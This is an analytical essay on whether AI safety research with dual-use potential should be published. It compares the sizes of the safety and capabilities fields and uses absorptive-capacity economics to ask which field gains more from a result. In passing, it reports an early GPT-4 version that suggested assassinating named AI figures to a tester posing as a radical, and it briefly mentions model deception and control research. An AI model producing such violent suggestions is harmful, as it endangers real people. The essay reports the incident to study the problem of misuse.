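# Publishing dual-use results from a small research field: the larger field's capacity to exploit them against the smaller field's loss from withholding them

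## What are the two arguments about publishing dual-use safety research?

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm through accidents or misuse. Much of it concerns alignment, which Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, define as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. The safety field is the small group of researchers whose main aim is to make such systems safe or aligned with human intentions. The capabilities field is the far larger group of researchers and engineers whose main aim is to make AI systems more able, efficient or useful. An early estimate in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers at about 300 to one.

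Safety and capabilities research need the same computing power and much of the same expertise, so a discovery in one often helps the other. A dual-use result is a finding, method or tool that can speed up both. The term comes from export control, where it covers goods with civil and military uses. Safety researchers disagree sharply about whether to publish such results by default.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique used to train popular chatbots, is a dual-use result. A developer asks people to compare a model's answers, trains a second model to predict which answers they prefer, and uses its predictions to train the first model further. Guest and colleagues note that developers have used RLHF both to get better summaries out of language models and to make models more likely to decline harmful requests. The technique therefore makes a chatbot safer and easier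 to sell. They add that a more useful GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would bring in more revenue, which OpenAI could spend on training its successor. A safety technique can therefore advance capabilities even when nobody learns anything new about how to build a stronger model.

Interpretability, research into how a trained neural network computes its outputs internally, is the case that safety researchers argue about most. It might help a developer detect deception by a model, but it might also show engineers how to design a better network. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the words in a text to one another, with numerous fundamental improvements. One researcher has suggested that understanding a network improves the ability to align it and the ability to strengthen it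 about equally. If so, any safety result good enough to matter is also dual-use.

Withholding a result means keeping it private or sharing it only with chosen people. Guest and colleagues recommend that decision-makers consider sharing some dual-use findings only with people who work on safeguards. They also warn that this will often be the wrong choice, because it goes against scientific norms of openness and makes findings harder to check and build on.

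### The case for withholding

*Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) is one of the bluntest statements of the case against publishing. Tamsin Leake posted it on 2 May 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers discuss their work. Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, a group working on agent foundations (roughly, the theory of what it is for a system to pursue goals).

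Leake argues that building an aligned superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability that pursues the goals people intended, is much harder than building just any superintelligence, and that many more people, with much more money and equipment, are attempting the easier task. Leake concludes that alignment researchers need to finish before capabilities researchers do, so a result that speeds up alignment doesn't help if it speeds up capabilities more. Leake therefore wants authors to ask, "does this help alignment more than capabilities?"

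Leake thinks very little research passes this test. A few changes can turn a design for an aligned system into a design for an unaligned one. Anyone can use published work that makes AI systems more understandable or helpful, and most of the people who want to use it are trying to make AI more powerful. Leake also rejects the arguments that an author may publish because the likely harm is small or because the idea is already known. Small harms add up, and drawing attention to a half-forgotten idea can still do damage.

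The obvious objection to secrecy is that the safety field can hardly solve alignment if its members stop sharing what they find. Leake concedes that secrecy would make the work harder, but thinks it would still be better than the current practice of open publication, because alignment needs more sequential time, meaning that more of its steps have to wait for earlier ones. The reasoning appears to be that extra readers can't speed up such work much, whereas every month that capabilities research gains leaves a month less for alignment. This is a serious point, but if alignment is a long chain of dependent steps, withholding one result can also delay everyone who needs it for the next step.

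How much this matters depends on who still sees a withheld result. Leake would like trusted alignment researchers to share ideas privately, but finds no infrastructure for this and so advises authors to keep their ideas to themselves. In practice, the safety field would then lose nearly everything it could have gained from those ideas. Leake plays down this loss by suggesting that alignment researchers may be more rational than capabilities researchers, and so more likely to have the ideas they need already. The post gives no evidence for this suggestion, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment researchers have the harder problem.

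Other people who favour withholding want to reduce what the smaller field loses by it. In 2023, James Payor made a milder version of the case in the comments on that year's forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a network. Payor admired a well-known series of papers on the circuits inside transformers, the networks behind modern language models, but still expected their publication to have done harm, because improving a network seems easier than understanding one and there is "a lot more attention/people/incentives for capabilities". He preferred to recruit through invitation-only workshops. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, told the post's authors that in an ideal world he would build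 a large interpretability community whose members shared freely among themselves, kept their work from outsiders and promised not to use it to advance capabilities.

### The case for publishing

In a comment under *Interpretability externalities case study* (2023), the post that drew these remarks, one of its authors said it was prompted by safety researchers worrying on Twitter that H3, a new language-model design, was a capabilities advance that came out of interpretability work. As a compromise, the post recommends that authors first share results with high capabilities potential with a few trusted people and publish the rest widely.

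One commenter thought even this too cautious. The commenter argued that publishing interpretability work is very good for relative progress because there are "so few people working on interp, and so many people working on capabilities". Anyone who wants to withhold it would therefore need a strong argument that interpretability in particular helps capabilities, and the commenter wasn't convinced by the arguments or the record.

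This argument rests on the view that someone working on another problem is unlikely to get more performance out of the training process by accident, because that is hard even for the many people trying to do it. Guest and colleagues similarly say that it might be surprising if incidental insights from alignment work had a major effect on capabilities, given how many people pursue capabilities directly. Another commenter was not reassured, noting that physicists who studied nuclear fission had not been working on weapons either, while plenty of other people were.

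The commenter agreed that an author who strongly suspects that a result advances capabilities should probably hold it back, just as a physicist with a specific reason to fear a bomb should. The commenter also accepted that publishing norms could substantially affect the speed of capabilities research, but thought they could substantially affect interpretability too, and judged that the proposed caution would do more harm than good. So the commenter and Leake disagree largely about the burden of proof. Leake wants authors to stay silent unless they can show that a result favours alignment, while the commenter wants them to publish unless they have a definite reason to think that it favours capabilities.

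Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose opinion the post includes, mostly agreed with the commenter. He wanted a large and thriving field, which has to include academics excited about making AI more capable, and he thought "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard for it. He still thought authors should ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. But he thought choosing what to research mattered more than choosing whether to publish, because a result that would be harmful to publish was probably not worth pursuing.

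### Why the same fact leads to opposite conclusions

Both sides accept that the capabilities field is much larger than the safety field, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Leake and Payor favour withholding results because of how much the larger field could do with them. The commenter favours publishing because a result is worth more to the smaller field, relative to what each field already has.

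Invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose that there are 300 safety researchers and 90,000 capabilities researchers, and that someone publishes an interpretability tool that saves each user one week of work a year. The tool suits safety work, so half of the safety researchers adopt it, against one in a hundred of the capabilities researchers. Here is what each field gains:

| | Safety field | Capabilities field |
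|---|---|---|
| Researchers who adopt the tool | 150 | 900 |
| Weeks saved per year | 150 | 900 |
| Share of the field's total working time | about 1% | about 0.02% |

The capabilities field gains six times as many weeks as the safety field, but the safety field's gain is about fifty times as large as a share of its working time. If there were nothing else to consider, the proportional figure would better show how the race between the two fields changes, because 900 extra weeks add very little to the millions that capabilities researchers work in a year.

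One of those 900 users might also notice something about how networks store information and turn it into a trick that saves every capabilities researcher a week a year. The capabilities field would then gain about 2% and overtake the safety field. People worry about this possibility when they say that a larger field can exploit an idea faster and more fully. Safety researchers can build on the tool too, and a follow-up that all 300 of them used would matter just as much to their field. We can't tell from the difference in size alone which of these follow-ups is more likely, or which would come sooner.

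### The safety margin as the standard

Comparing the two effects requires a common unit, and the natural one is time. The time saved by a result is how much sooner a field reaches a given goal because it has that result. The safety margin is the date dangerous capabilities arrive minus the date adequate safety methods are ready. Suppose that dangerous capabilities would arrive in January 2035 and adequate safety methods in January 2036, a margin of minus twelve months. If publishing a result brings the safety methods forward by three months and the dangerous capabilities by one, the margin improves to minus ten months. If the two savings are swapped, it worsens to minus fourteen.

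When publishing widens the margin, or makes a negative margin less negative, the small field's loss from withholding outweighs the large field's capacity to exploit the result. When publishing narrows the margin, the reverse is true. The comparison is with what would have happened if the author had withheld the result, including the chance that someone else would have found it anyway.

People on both sides already use a similar standard. Leake asks whether a result helps alignment more than capabilities, and the commenter referred to "relative" progress. Guest and colleagues want a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on capabilities. This is slightly different, because if one field has further to go, the gap between the two finishing dates can change while the ratio of speeds stays the same. The margin is also a considerable simplification, since neither danger nor adequate safety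 is likely to arrive on a single day, and researchers disagree about what would count as either.

Some people would reject the standard itself. Davidmanheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, sees a strong argument that humans should stop building more capable AI systems, or at least slow down, because the risks are plausibly large and poorly understood. Someone who agrees may care most about total delay, and so object to any speed-up of capabilities, even where safety gains more from the same result. Guest and colleagues also mention the view that alignment work will become easier once researchers can study more capable systems and get help from them. If so, improving the balance between the fields matters less now than it will later.

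Misuse is a separate problem, because a system that does exactly what it is told can still do great harm if the wrong person gives the orders. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem. They describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as a radical opposed to AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in AI, named them and gave reasons. OpenAI never intended to release that version. But people who would skip the harmlessness training could also use a published method for making models more obedient. Someone who judges publication by the risk of misuse could therefore want to withhold such a method even if it widened the safety margin.

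## How much larger is the capabilities field, and which of its researchers count?

Estimates of the capabilities field's size range from about ten to about a thousand times that of the safety field, mainly because people disagree about whom to include. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, but many of them build things like fraud detectors and shopping recommendations, and would have no use for a paper on deception by language models. Far fewer people build the most advanced models, and even fewer work on any one problem that a safety researcher might write about.

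### People

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post, has the best recent count of safety researchers. It estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one), with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The author listed 70 technical organisations and guessed intuitively how many people at each worked on safety, after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. The author's 2022 count was about 300 technical workers, so the technical field roughly doubled in three years. The technical figure matters more here because dual-use results come mainly from technical work.

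The count of technical safety researchers may well be too low. It included 30 people for Google DeepMind's safety team, which a commenter thought had more than 40. The author agreed that the count could miss many staff at AI laboratories who work on safety only some of the time. Another commenter noticed that each new count also raises the numbers for earlier years, and inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher than the present count, or 900 to 1,200. That inference is probably too strong, because the author had also changed the method. The author now assumes that every organisation has always been its present size, which raises the numbers for early years whether or not anyone was missed.

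The capabilities side has no comparable count. In 2023 Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, used an explicitly rough figure of 300,000 AI workers, which is 500 for each of the 600 technical safety researchers. But the 300,000 figure is two years older than the 600, and a commenter on the 2025 count estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40% a year, citing OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 and a rough doubling of machine-learning papers every two years. Two years of growth at that rate would turn 300,000 workers into 500,000 to 590,000, and the ratio would be closer to a thousand to one.

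Counting only the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most advanced models, gives a very different ratio. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) gives a headcount of about 5,300 for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Adding OpenAI's roughly 3,000 in 2025 brings the total to over 8,000, but that includes salespeople, lawyers and all other staff. If about half of them work on building models, and Google DeepMind and a few others have comparable staffs, then 5,000 to 10,000 people do frontier capabilities work. This estimate is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It puts the ratio between 8 and 17 to one.

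Safety teams inside these companies are hard to classify. Their members are trying to make models safe, but their employer can put their findings straight into a product, whether or not they are published. If the teams at OpenAI and Anthropic each have about 30 people, the number counted at Google DeepMind, the three together have around 100. Excluding them reduces the safety field from 600 to 500 and raises the frontier ratio to between 10 and 20 to one. Excluding larger teams would have a greater effect. If there were 300 safety researchers in the laboratories and 500 outside, leaving out the laboratory teams would reduce the field from 800 to 500 and raise the ratio by more than half.

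### Papers

Papers are easier to count than people, although deciding which ones are about safety still takes judgment. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 by the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes, one of them for the safety of advanced AI. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, when there were about eleven other papers for every safety paper. Not all of the others are capabilities papers, since two of the classes cover reliability and fairness.

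Eleven to one is much less lopsided than a thousand to one, but it counts safety papers written mostly by people outside the safety field as defined here. A search of the full texts, done for the dataset, found links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders in only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that could be retrieved. Most of the others presumably come from academics who write about safety among other things. Counting only the safety papers with such a link gives a ratio of about 70 to one for 2026. By the dataset's own estimate, the search missed about a tenth of affiliations, which is too few to change the ratio much.

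In the same dataset, about 600 safety papers across all years have a link to a safety organisation or funder, or one for every 89 papers outside the safety class. Up to 232 of the 600 have authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and without those papers there could be as few as one for every 145. The laboratories therefore account for a larger share of the safety field's published work than the headcount suggests, partly because their researchers often mentor or write with people elsewhere.

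All these figures leave out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, and a lot of safety research appears nowhere else. The dataset contains only nine papers on control, research into how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Counts of conference papers are therefore a poor measure of how much work the safety field does on some subjects.

Older estimates of safety's share were lower. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University put it at 2% of all AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, or about 49 other papers for each one on safety. ETO's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, used data to the end of 2023 and found fast growth from this small base. ETO's share is lower because it counts safety articles against all AI research, most of which never reaches the three big conferences,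 and not because it defines safety more strictly. The country totals in ETO's *AI safety* imply about 56,000 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, over twenty times as many as the conference dataset has in a longer period, and the top ten corporate publishers include Robert Bosch, a German engineering company.

A different boundary between the fields gives yet another ratio. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) had 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, about one in eight. There are no widely accepted standards for what counts as safety research, as ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* points out, so anyone who quotes a ratio of papers should say which definition it uses.

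Publications are least useful for judging the laboratories. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*, Finke used a language model to classify, by title, 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share seemed to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Commenters replied that Finke had missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site, and that laboratories rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. If so, a company could put nearly all its effort into capabilities and still publish mostly safety research.

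### Money

Manifund, an online grantmaking platform, lists philanthropic funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The table adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Manifund warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is set aside for catastrophic risks in general, so some of it will go to causes other than AI safety. The table also leaves out government grants and what companies spend on their own safety teams.

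Even so, the whole philanthropic total is small next to one laboratory's spending on computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of serving paying customers and an estimate for free users, and concluded that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use, compared with $1.20 billion a year earlier. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, Anthropic alone will spend over six times as much on this computing as all the listed philanthropists expect to give, not counting its spending on salaries.

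The only full-year figure for 2025 is less precise because it includes the cost of serving customers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) puts Anthropic's infrastructure spending that year at $7.3 billion, about thirteen times the philanthropic total.

None of these sources includes figures for laboratories' spending on safety, and even a small share of their budgets would change the ratio. If 5% of Anthropic's spending on research computing went to safety work, that would be about $600 million a year, a third of what the philanthropists expect to give in 2026. Counting it as safety spending instead of capabilities spending would lower the ratio from 6.4 to one to 4.6 to one. But this comparison covers only one company, and the gap would be much wider if it included every laboratory's research budget.

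### Can a safety researcher get lost in the crowd?

The commenter who argued for publishing interpretability research doubted it would add much to the work of so many capabilities researchers. Steiner disagreed. He started from the familiar estimate of about 300,000 AI workers to 300 alignment workers, or a thousand to one, but thought that hardly any of the 300,000 do work that competes with a given piece of safety research. He used robustness to show why.

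Robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly on unusual inputs. A safety researcher might study it as one part of an alignment plan, but someone else could use the results to make AI systems work in new settings and ignore the rest of the plan. Steiner noted that only about 50 papers at ICML in 2022 were about robustness in deep learning, so a researcher who did one good paper's worth of work would add about a fiftieth to the subfield. He argued that the wider field is large enough to make one person's effect small, but not negligible.

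One in 50 overstates the paper's share of the field, because it counts only one year of ICML. If NeurIPS and ICLR each accepted about as many robustness papers, the share would be one in 150, and counting preprints would shrink it further. But one in 150 is still 2,000 times larger than one in 300,000, so this part of the argument holds.

Steiner then narrowed the crowd again. Many of the ICML papers proposed something like a simple trick to protect language models from adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Such tricks are useful for products, but they aren't meant for designing an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most things. Someone who works on alignment because they expect such systems will look for a different kind of robustness, which matters more for both aligning and building a superintelligent system. Steiner guessed that the equivalent of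 about ten people worked on this kind. A few hundred people worked on robustness some of the time, and 300 people who each gave it a thirtieth of their effort, for example, would count as ten.

He explained the small number by saying that most AI research isn't aimed at the distant future. Safety research is, so safety researchers tend to choose the problems that matter most for very powerful AI. That makes their work valuable for alignment, but also more likely to speed up development of the systems they worry about.

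The figure of ten is the weakest step in the argument, and nothing in the argument measures it. As a partial check, the conference dataset has 298 safety papers on adversarial robustness across 23 conferences, an average of 13 each, compared with Steiner's 50 for robustness of every kind. A narrower definition therefore greatly reduces the count, at least among published papers. But the average hides growth over the period, and a paper can count as safety research without having much to do with superintelligence.

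A bigger problem is that the leading laboratories now say openly that they are trying to build very advanced AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI systems to build better AI systems, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. It is much harder to argue that people working on such a plan aren't doing future-oriented research. If one in a hundred of the 5,000 to 10,000 frontier researchers worked on a particular problem, that would be 50 to 100 people, and a safety researcher at a university would never see most of their results.

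Headcounts may also understate how much work gets done. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that capabilities may therefore advance faster than safety work.

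The number of researchers using a result can also grow after it is published. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) counts 25 arXiv papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time the technique had become standard practice. Counting the people who worked on RLHF in 2021 would have underestimated its later audience by a factor of about seventy.

"The crowd" can mean either the people who might have found a result anyway, whom Steiner estimated at about ten, or the much larger group who could use it once it was published. If ten people are working on a problem and 5,000 engineers could apply the answer, a safety researcher who solves it first and publishes may give all 5,000 the answer much earlier than they would otherwise have had it. If 100 people are working on it, someone else will probably find the answer soon, so publishing makes less difference to both safety and capabilities. The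 growth of the laboratories since 2023 has therefore probably weakened Steiner's argument as it applies to problems they already work on, but less so for problems that only safety researchers have thought to study.

### Ratios for later use

The ratios below use the estimates above. The frontier figures depend on the guess of 5,000 to 10,000 researchers. The subfield row compares the likely competitors with a single safety researcher, because nobody has counted both the safety and the capabilities researchers in a subfield.

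| Comparison | Capabilities side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 300,000 to 590,000 AI workers | 600 technical researchers | 500 to 1,000 to one |
| Frontier laboratories, counting their safety teams as safety | 5,000 to 10,000 researchers | 600 | 8 to 17 to one |
| Frontier laboratories, leaving their safety teams out | 5,000 to 10,000 researchers | 500 | 10 to 20 to one |
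| One subfield | 10 (Steiner's guess) to 100 competitors | 1 researcher | 10 to 100 to one |

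## Why might a larger field get more out of the same published idea?

Reading a published paper takes few resources, but to use it a reader has to notice it, understand it, see what it is good for and have the means to try it. Economists call a group's ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. They have argued, with some evidence, that this capacity grows with the research a group already does. If so, a large field may get more out of an idea than the small field that produced it.

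### Learning takes research

Economists long treated public knowledge as something that anyone could pick up for free. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued instead that firms do research partly to be able to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. In their model, a firm's new knowledge is its own research plus a share of what is available outside. For a single firm, the equation is:

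z = M + γ(M, β) × (θR + T)

- z is the new knowledge the firm ends up with.
- M is the firm's own research.
- R is the research of all its rivals together.
- θ is the fraction of the rivals' research that leaks out, between 0 and 1.
- T is useful knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities.
- β is the difficulty of learning from outside knowledge.
- γ is the share of the available outside knowledge that the firm can absorb, between 0 and 1. It rises with M and falls with β.

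Because γ depends on M, a firm that cuts its own research also loses some of its ability to use everyone else's.

Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, proposed a simple formula for γ. If nobody learns without effort, it reduces to aM / (1 + aM), where a measures how much a firm's own research helps it learn. Suppose a is 0.01, a small group does 10 units of research, and a large one does 1,000. Other firms do 200 units, half of which leaks out, and universities add 10, so both groups can draw on the same 110 units.

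| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Own research | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share of outside knowledge absorbed | 9% | 91% |
| Outside knowledge absorbed | 10 | 100 |
| Gain relative to own research | 100% | 10% |

The large group gains ten times as much from the same outside knowledge, but this adds only a tenth to what it already has, while the small group doubles what it has. So one equation can produce both a larger absolute gain for the large field and a larger relative gain for the small one.

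The relative gain depends on the shape of the curve, and Grünfeld notes that an S-shaped one may be more realistic. On such a curve, a group with too little expertise learns almost nothing and could gain less than the large group by either measure. The safety field is unlikely to be in that position with its own results, which its members are well prepared to understand, but it could be with engineering results from the large laboratories.

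When a field is already large, extra size adds little to what it absorbs. Doubling the large group's research to 2,000 units would raise what it absorbs from 100 units to only about 105. A field of 300,000 people may not learn much more from a paper than a field of 5,000, though it may have more places to use what it learns.

Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, object that γ does not depend on how much there is to absorb. In the example, the small group would absorb 9% of outside knowledge whether there were 110 units of it or 11,000, which is hard to believe because its members have limited time to read. Leahy and Neary also discuss a formula by Kamien and Zang that avoids this problem. Under that formula, if research is moderately difficult to absorb, quadrupling outside research only doubles what a group absorbs.

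Some evidence also counts against a strict reading of the equation. *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (2022) studied firms in an economy that was catching up with richer ones. Established firms that did no research still gained from outside knowledge, both from their own industry and from others, while those that did research seemed to gain only from their own industry. The paper explains this by suggesting that firms can build absorptive capacity without doing formal research. In AI, that would mean product engineers contribute to absorptive capacity as well as researchers, since someone who works on a chatbot every day may see a use for a new training method without having written a paper.

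### What a group already knows

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) traces the effect to how people learn. People retain new knowledge better when they can connect it to something they already know. The paper cites an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. The Pascal students better understood the concepts the two languages share.

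An organisation may rely on gatekeepers, staff who follow outside work and explain it to their colleagues, but the colleagues need some background to understand the explanation. The safety teams inside the large AI laboratories are well placed to be gatekeepers because they read the safety literature and work alongside people who train the next model. A laboratory with such a team can probably absorb a safety result much more easily than its total headcount would suggest.

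Cohen and Levinthal also recommend exposing many people with different backgrounds to outside work when nobody knows where a useful idea will come from or where in the organisation it will fit. This favours a large field. Suppose that each capabilities researcher who sees an interpretability paper has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spotting a way to make models stronger. If 10,000 of them see it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, compared with 5% if only 500 do.

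But a small field's prior knowledge can make up for its smaller numbers. By the same arithmetic, if each of 500 safety researchers has a one in 500 chance of spotting a use for the paper in safety work, the chance that at least one does is also about 63%. Treating people's chances as independent probably overstates the large field's chance, because thousands of people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

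Groups can also lose the ability to learn. In what Cohen and Levinthal call lockout, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving subject may no longer recognise important developments in it, so it sees no reason to invest again. Hiring experts doesn't easily solve this, because new staff need time to learn how the firm works. A capabilities group that has ignored some part of alignment could miss an important result there even if the paper is free. This may not prevent exploitation for long, since a striking demonstration can quickly draw attention to a subject.

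Cohen and Levinthal's evidence for this is indirect. They combined a survey of research managers with figures on the research spending of 1,719 business units in American manufacturing from 1975 to 1977. If firms do research partly to be able to learn, they should spend more on it when useful outside knowledge is harder to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic science is harder for firms to absorb than applied science because it is less closely aimed at their needs. Research spending did rise more with the relevance of basic science than with that of applied science. In one version of the analysis, the estimated effect was 0.189 for the basic sciences and −0.080 for the applied ones.

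This supports the idea that firms pay to be able to learn, but Cohen and Levinthal didn't measure how much any firm learned. They also measured research as a percentage of sales, to remove the effect of firm size. Their data therefore can't show that a large group learns more than a small one equally devoted to research.

Which field gains more from a published result depends partly on how hard the result is to absorb. When outside knowledge needs no special expertise, a firm's own research makes no difference to how much it can absorb. A short recipe with working code comes close to this, so almost anyone in either field could use it. A result that depends on years of earlier work is far harder to absorb, and the advantage goes to whoever did that work. For an alignment result, that may well be the smaller field.

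Lane and Lubatkin (1998), in *Relative absorptive capacity and interorganizational learning*, generalised this last point. They argued that an organisation's ability to learn from another depends on how similar the two are, both in their basic knowledge and in how they organise and reward their work. In a sample of research alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms, measures of this similarity explained learning better than research spending did.

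Safety researchers' knowledge is closest to that in a safety paper, so each of them should get more out of it than a reader in the larger field, though how much more is unclear. Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012), in *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, used citations between partners' patents to track learning in alliances over time, and found that technological similarity increased learning only modestly. Interpretability and robustness researchers in the two fields also have much the same training and use many of the same tools. For their papers, the difference in background may be too small to offset a large difference in the number of readers.

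### Who gains most from a publication

Absorptive capacity determines who can use a published idea, but an author deciding whether to publish also has to ask who would have had the idea anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) combines both questions in a framework for AI research that people could use to do harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about their framework in terms of deliberate misuse, such as someone using a language model to produce fake news. AI laboratories aren't attackers in this sense. But in a short, tentative appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the framework could also cover unintended harm, with attackers replaced by careless users or users who put other goals ahead of safety. A company that uses a safety result to build a stronger model before anyone can control it would fit that description. One of the appendix's examples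 is serious, a biology laboratory whose poor safety standards risk an outbreak, but its machine learning examples, such as a text generator that produces offensive output, are much milder.

Shevlane and Dafoe divide the capacity to absorb and apply a publication into receptiveness, sufficiency and transferability. Receptiveness is whether potential users will read and understand it. Sufficiency is how much of what they need is in the publication, and how much money and knowledge they still have to find elsewhere. Transferability is how easily someone can turn knowledge meant for defence into a means of attack, or the reverse.

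An interpretability tool shows how these factors differ. Laboratory staff who work on interpretability will probably read the paper, so receptiveness is high. If the author tested the tool only on a small model, using it on a leading one will take computing power and engineers, which a rich laboratory can supply. Transferability depends on whether understanding a network helps anyone to make it stronger. That is mostly a property of the finding, and more engineers won't help if the finding offers no such improvement. Size therefore helps a field most with results that transfer easily but take a lot of work to apply.

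Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication has the greatest effect on people who are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". Less capable people can't use the result, and more capable people would probably have found it themselves.

Different groups benefit most from different parts of a publication. A strong scientific insight matters most to capable groups that couldn't quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to weaker groups, since strong ones can rebuild it from the paper. A trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, matter most to groups that can't afford the training. Publishing the insight but withholding the code therefore does little to hold back the leading laboratories.

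The leading laboratories may often be too far ahead to gain much directly from a published idea. If a safety researcher finds a cheaper way to train language models, a company with hundreds of people already working on training costs will probably find it soon, or may have it already. Publication would then help smaller companies and universities more. It could still shorten the time to dangerous capabilities if stronger competitors pushed the leaders to move faster.

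This argument is much weaker for a problem that only safety researchers study. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss an extreme case in which only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, so the zone extends to even the most capable users. Neglect can have the same effect as difficulty. A laboratory may be able to discover something about how models represent goals, but it won't if nobody there looks. The laboratory is then inside the zone for that result, and its size and skill increase what it gains from publication.

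A country far behind the technological frontier has more to copy, which could help it catch up, but it may lack the capacity to absorb new knowledge. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, argue that countries near the frontier will benefit from new knowledge while those with little absorptive capacity fall further behind. Criscuolo and Narula (2002), in *A novel approach to national technological accumulation and absorptive capacity*, propose a non-linear relationship between a country's absorptive capacity and its distance from the frontier. As a country gets close, it has to rely more on its own research and on actively seeking knowledge abroad. Countries differ from research fields in many ways, but the comparison suggests that being ahead helps a group understand new work and leaves it with less to learn. A laboratory can also be ahead in one area,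 such as training methods, and behind in another, such as research on deception.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common reason for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If five groups each publish because they expect the other four to, the result becomes public even if all five would have preferred to keep it secret. But a single author estimating how publication would affect the safety margin also needs to consider what the other groups are likely to do, and may therefore reach a different decision about the same paper.

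The small field can also benefit when others build on its work. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) discusses how firms that publish research benefit from outside follow-up work, and how a strong research capability of their own helps them do so. Safety researchers could benefit in the same way if capabilities researchers extended safety ideas in public, but they would gain little from a company that kept its improvements private.

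### What money, engineers and AI agents add

The 1989 equation ends with knowledge. A laboratory then uses that knowledge as an input, and the laboratory's size affects how much the knowledge is worth. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026, so a technique that cut that bill by 1% would have saved the company about $59 million. The same technique would save $10,000 for a safety group that spends $1 million on computing. The savings would differ this much even if both understood the technique equally well.

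Large budgets also let a laboratory find out whether an idea works at scale. Many methods that improve a small model do nothing for a large one, and outside researchers often can't afford to test them on a large model. A laboratory's engineers can add a promising method to existing training code, test it on models of several sizes and drop it if the gain disappears. *The network advantage* (2026), which is about AI patents, likewise argues that firms with more absorptive capacity are better placed to turn AI research into products.

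AI agents, which can carry out many steps of a task on their own, may now do some of the work of testing and using published ideas. An agent can read a paper, write the code and run a small experiment. The most relevant figure comes from Anthropic, which credits its Claude models with 90% of code contributions in a document meant to attract investors. That figure doesn't measure how many outside ideas the models read, tested or put to use.

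Even so, cheap agents could let a laboratory exploit obscure safety papers that its staff have no time to test. The conference dataset described above had 954 retrievable safety papers from 2026. If an engineer needed a week to test the main idea of each, ten engineers would take nearly two years. If an agent could run the same test for $1,000, a laboratory could test all 954 at once for less than $1 million, about a six-thousandth of what Anthropic spent on research computing in half a year.

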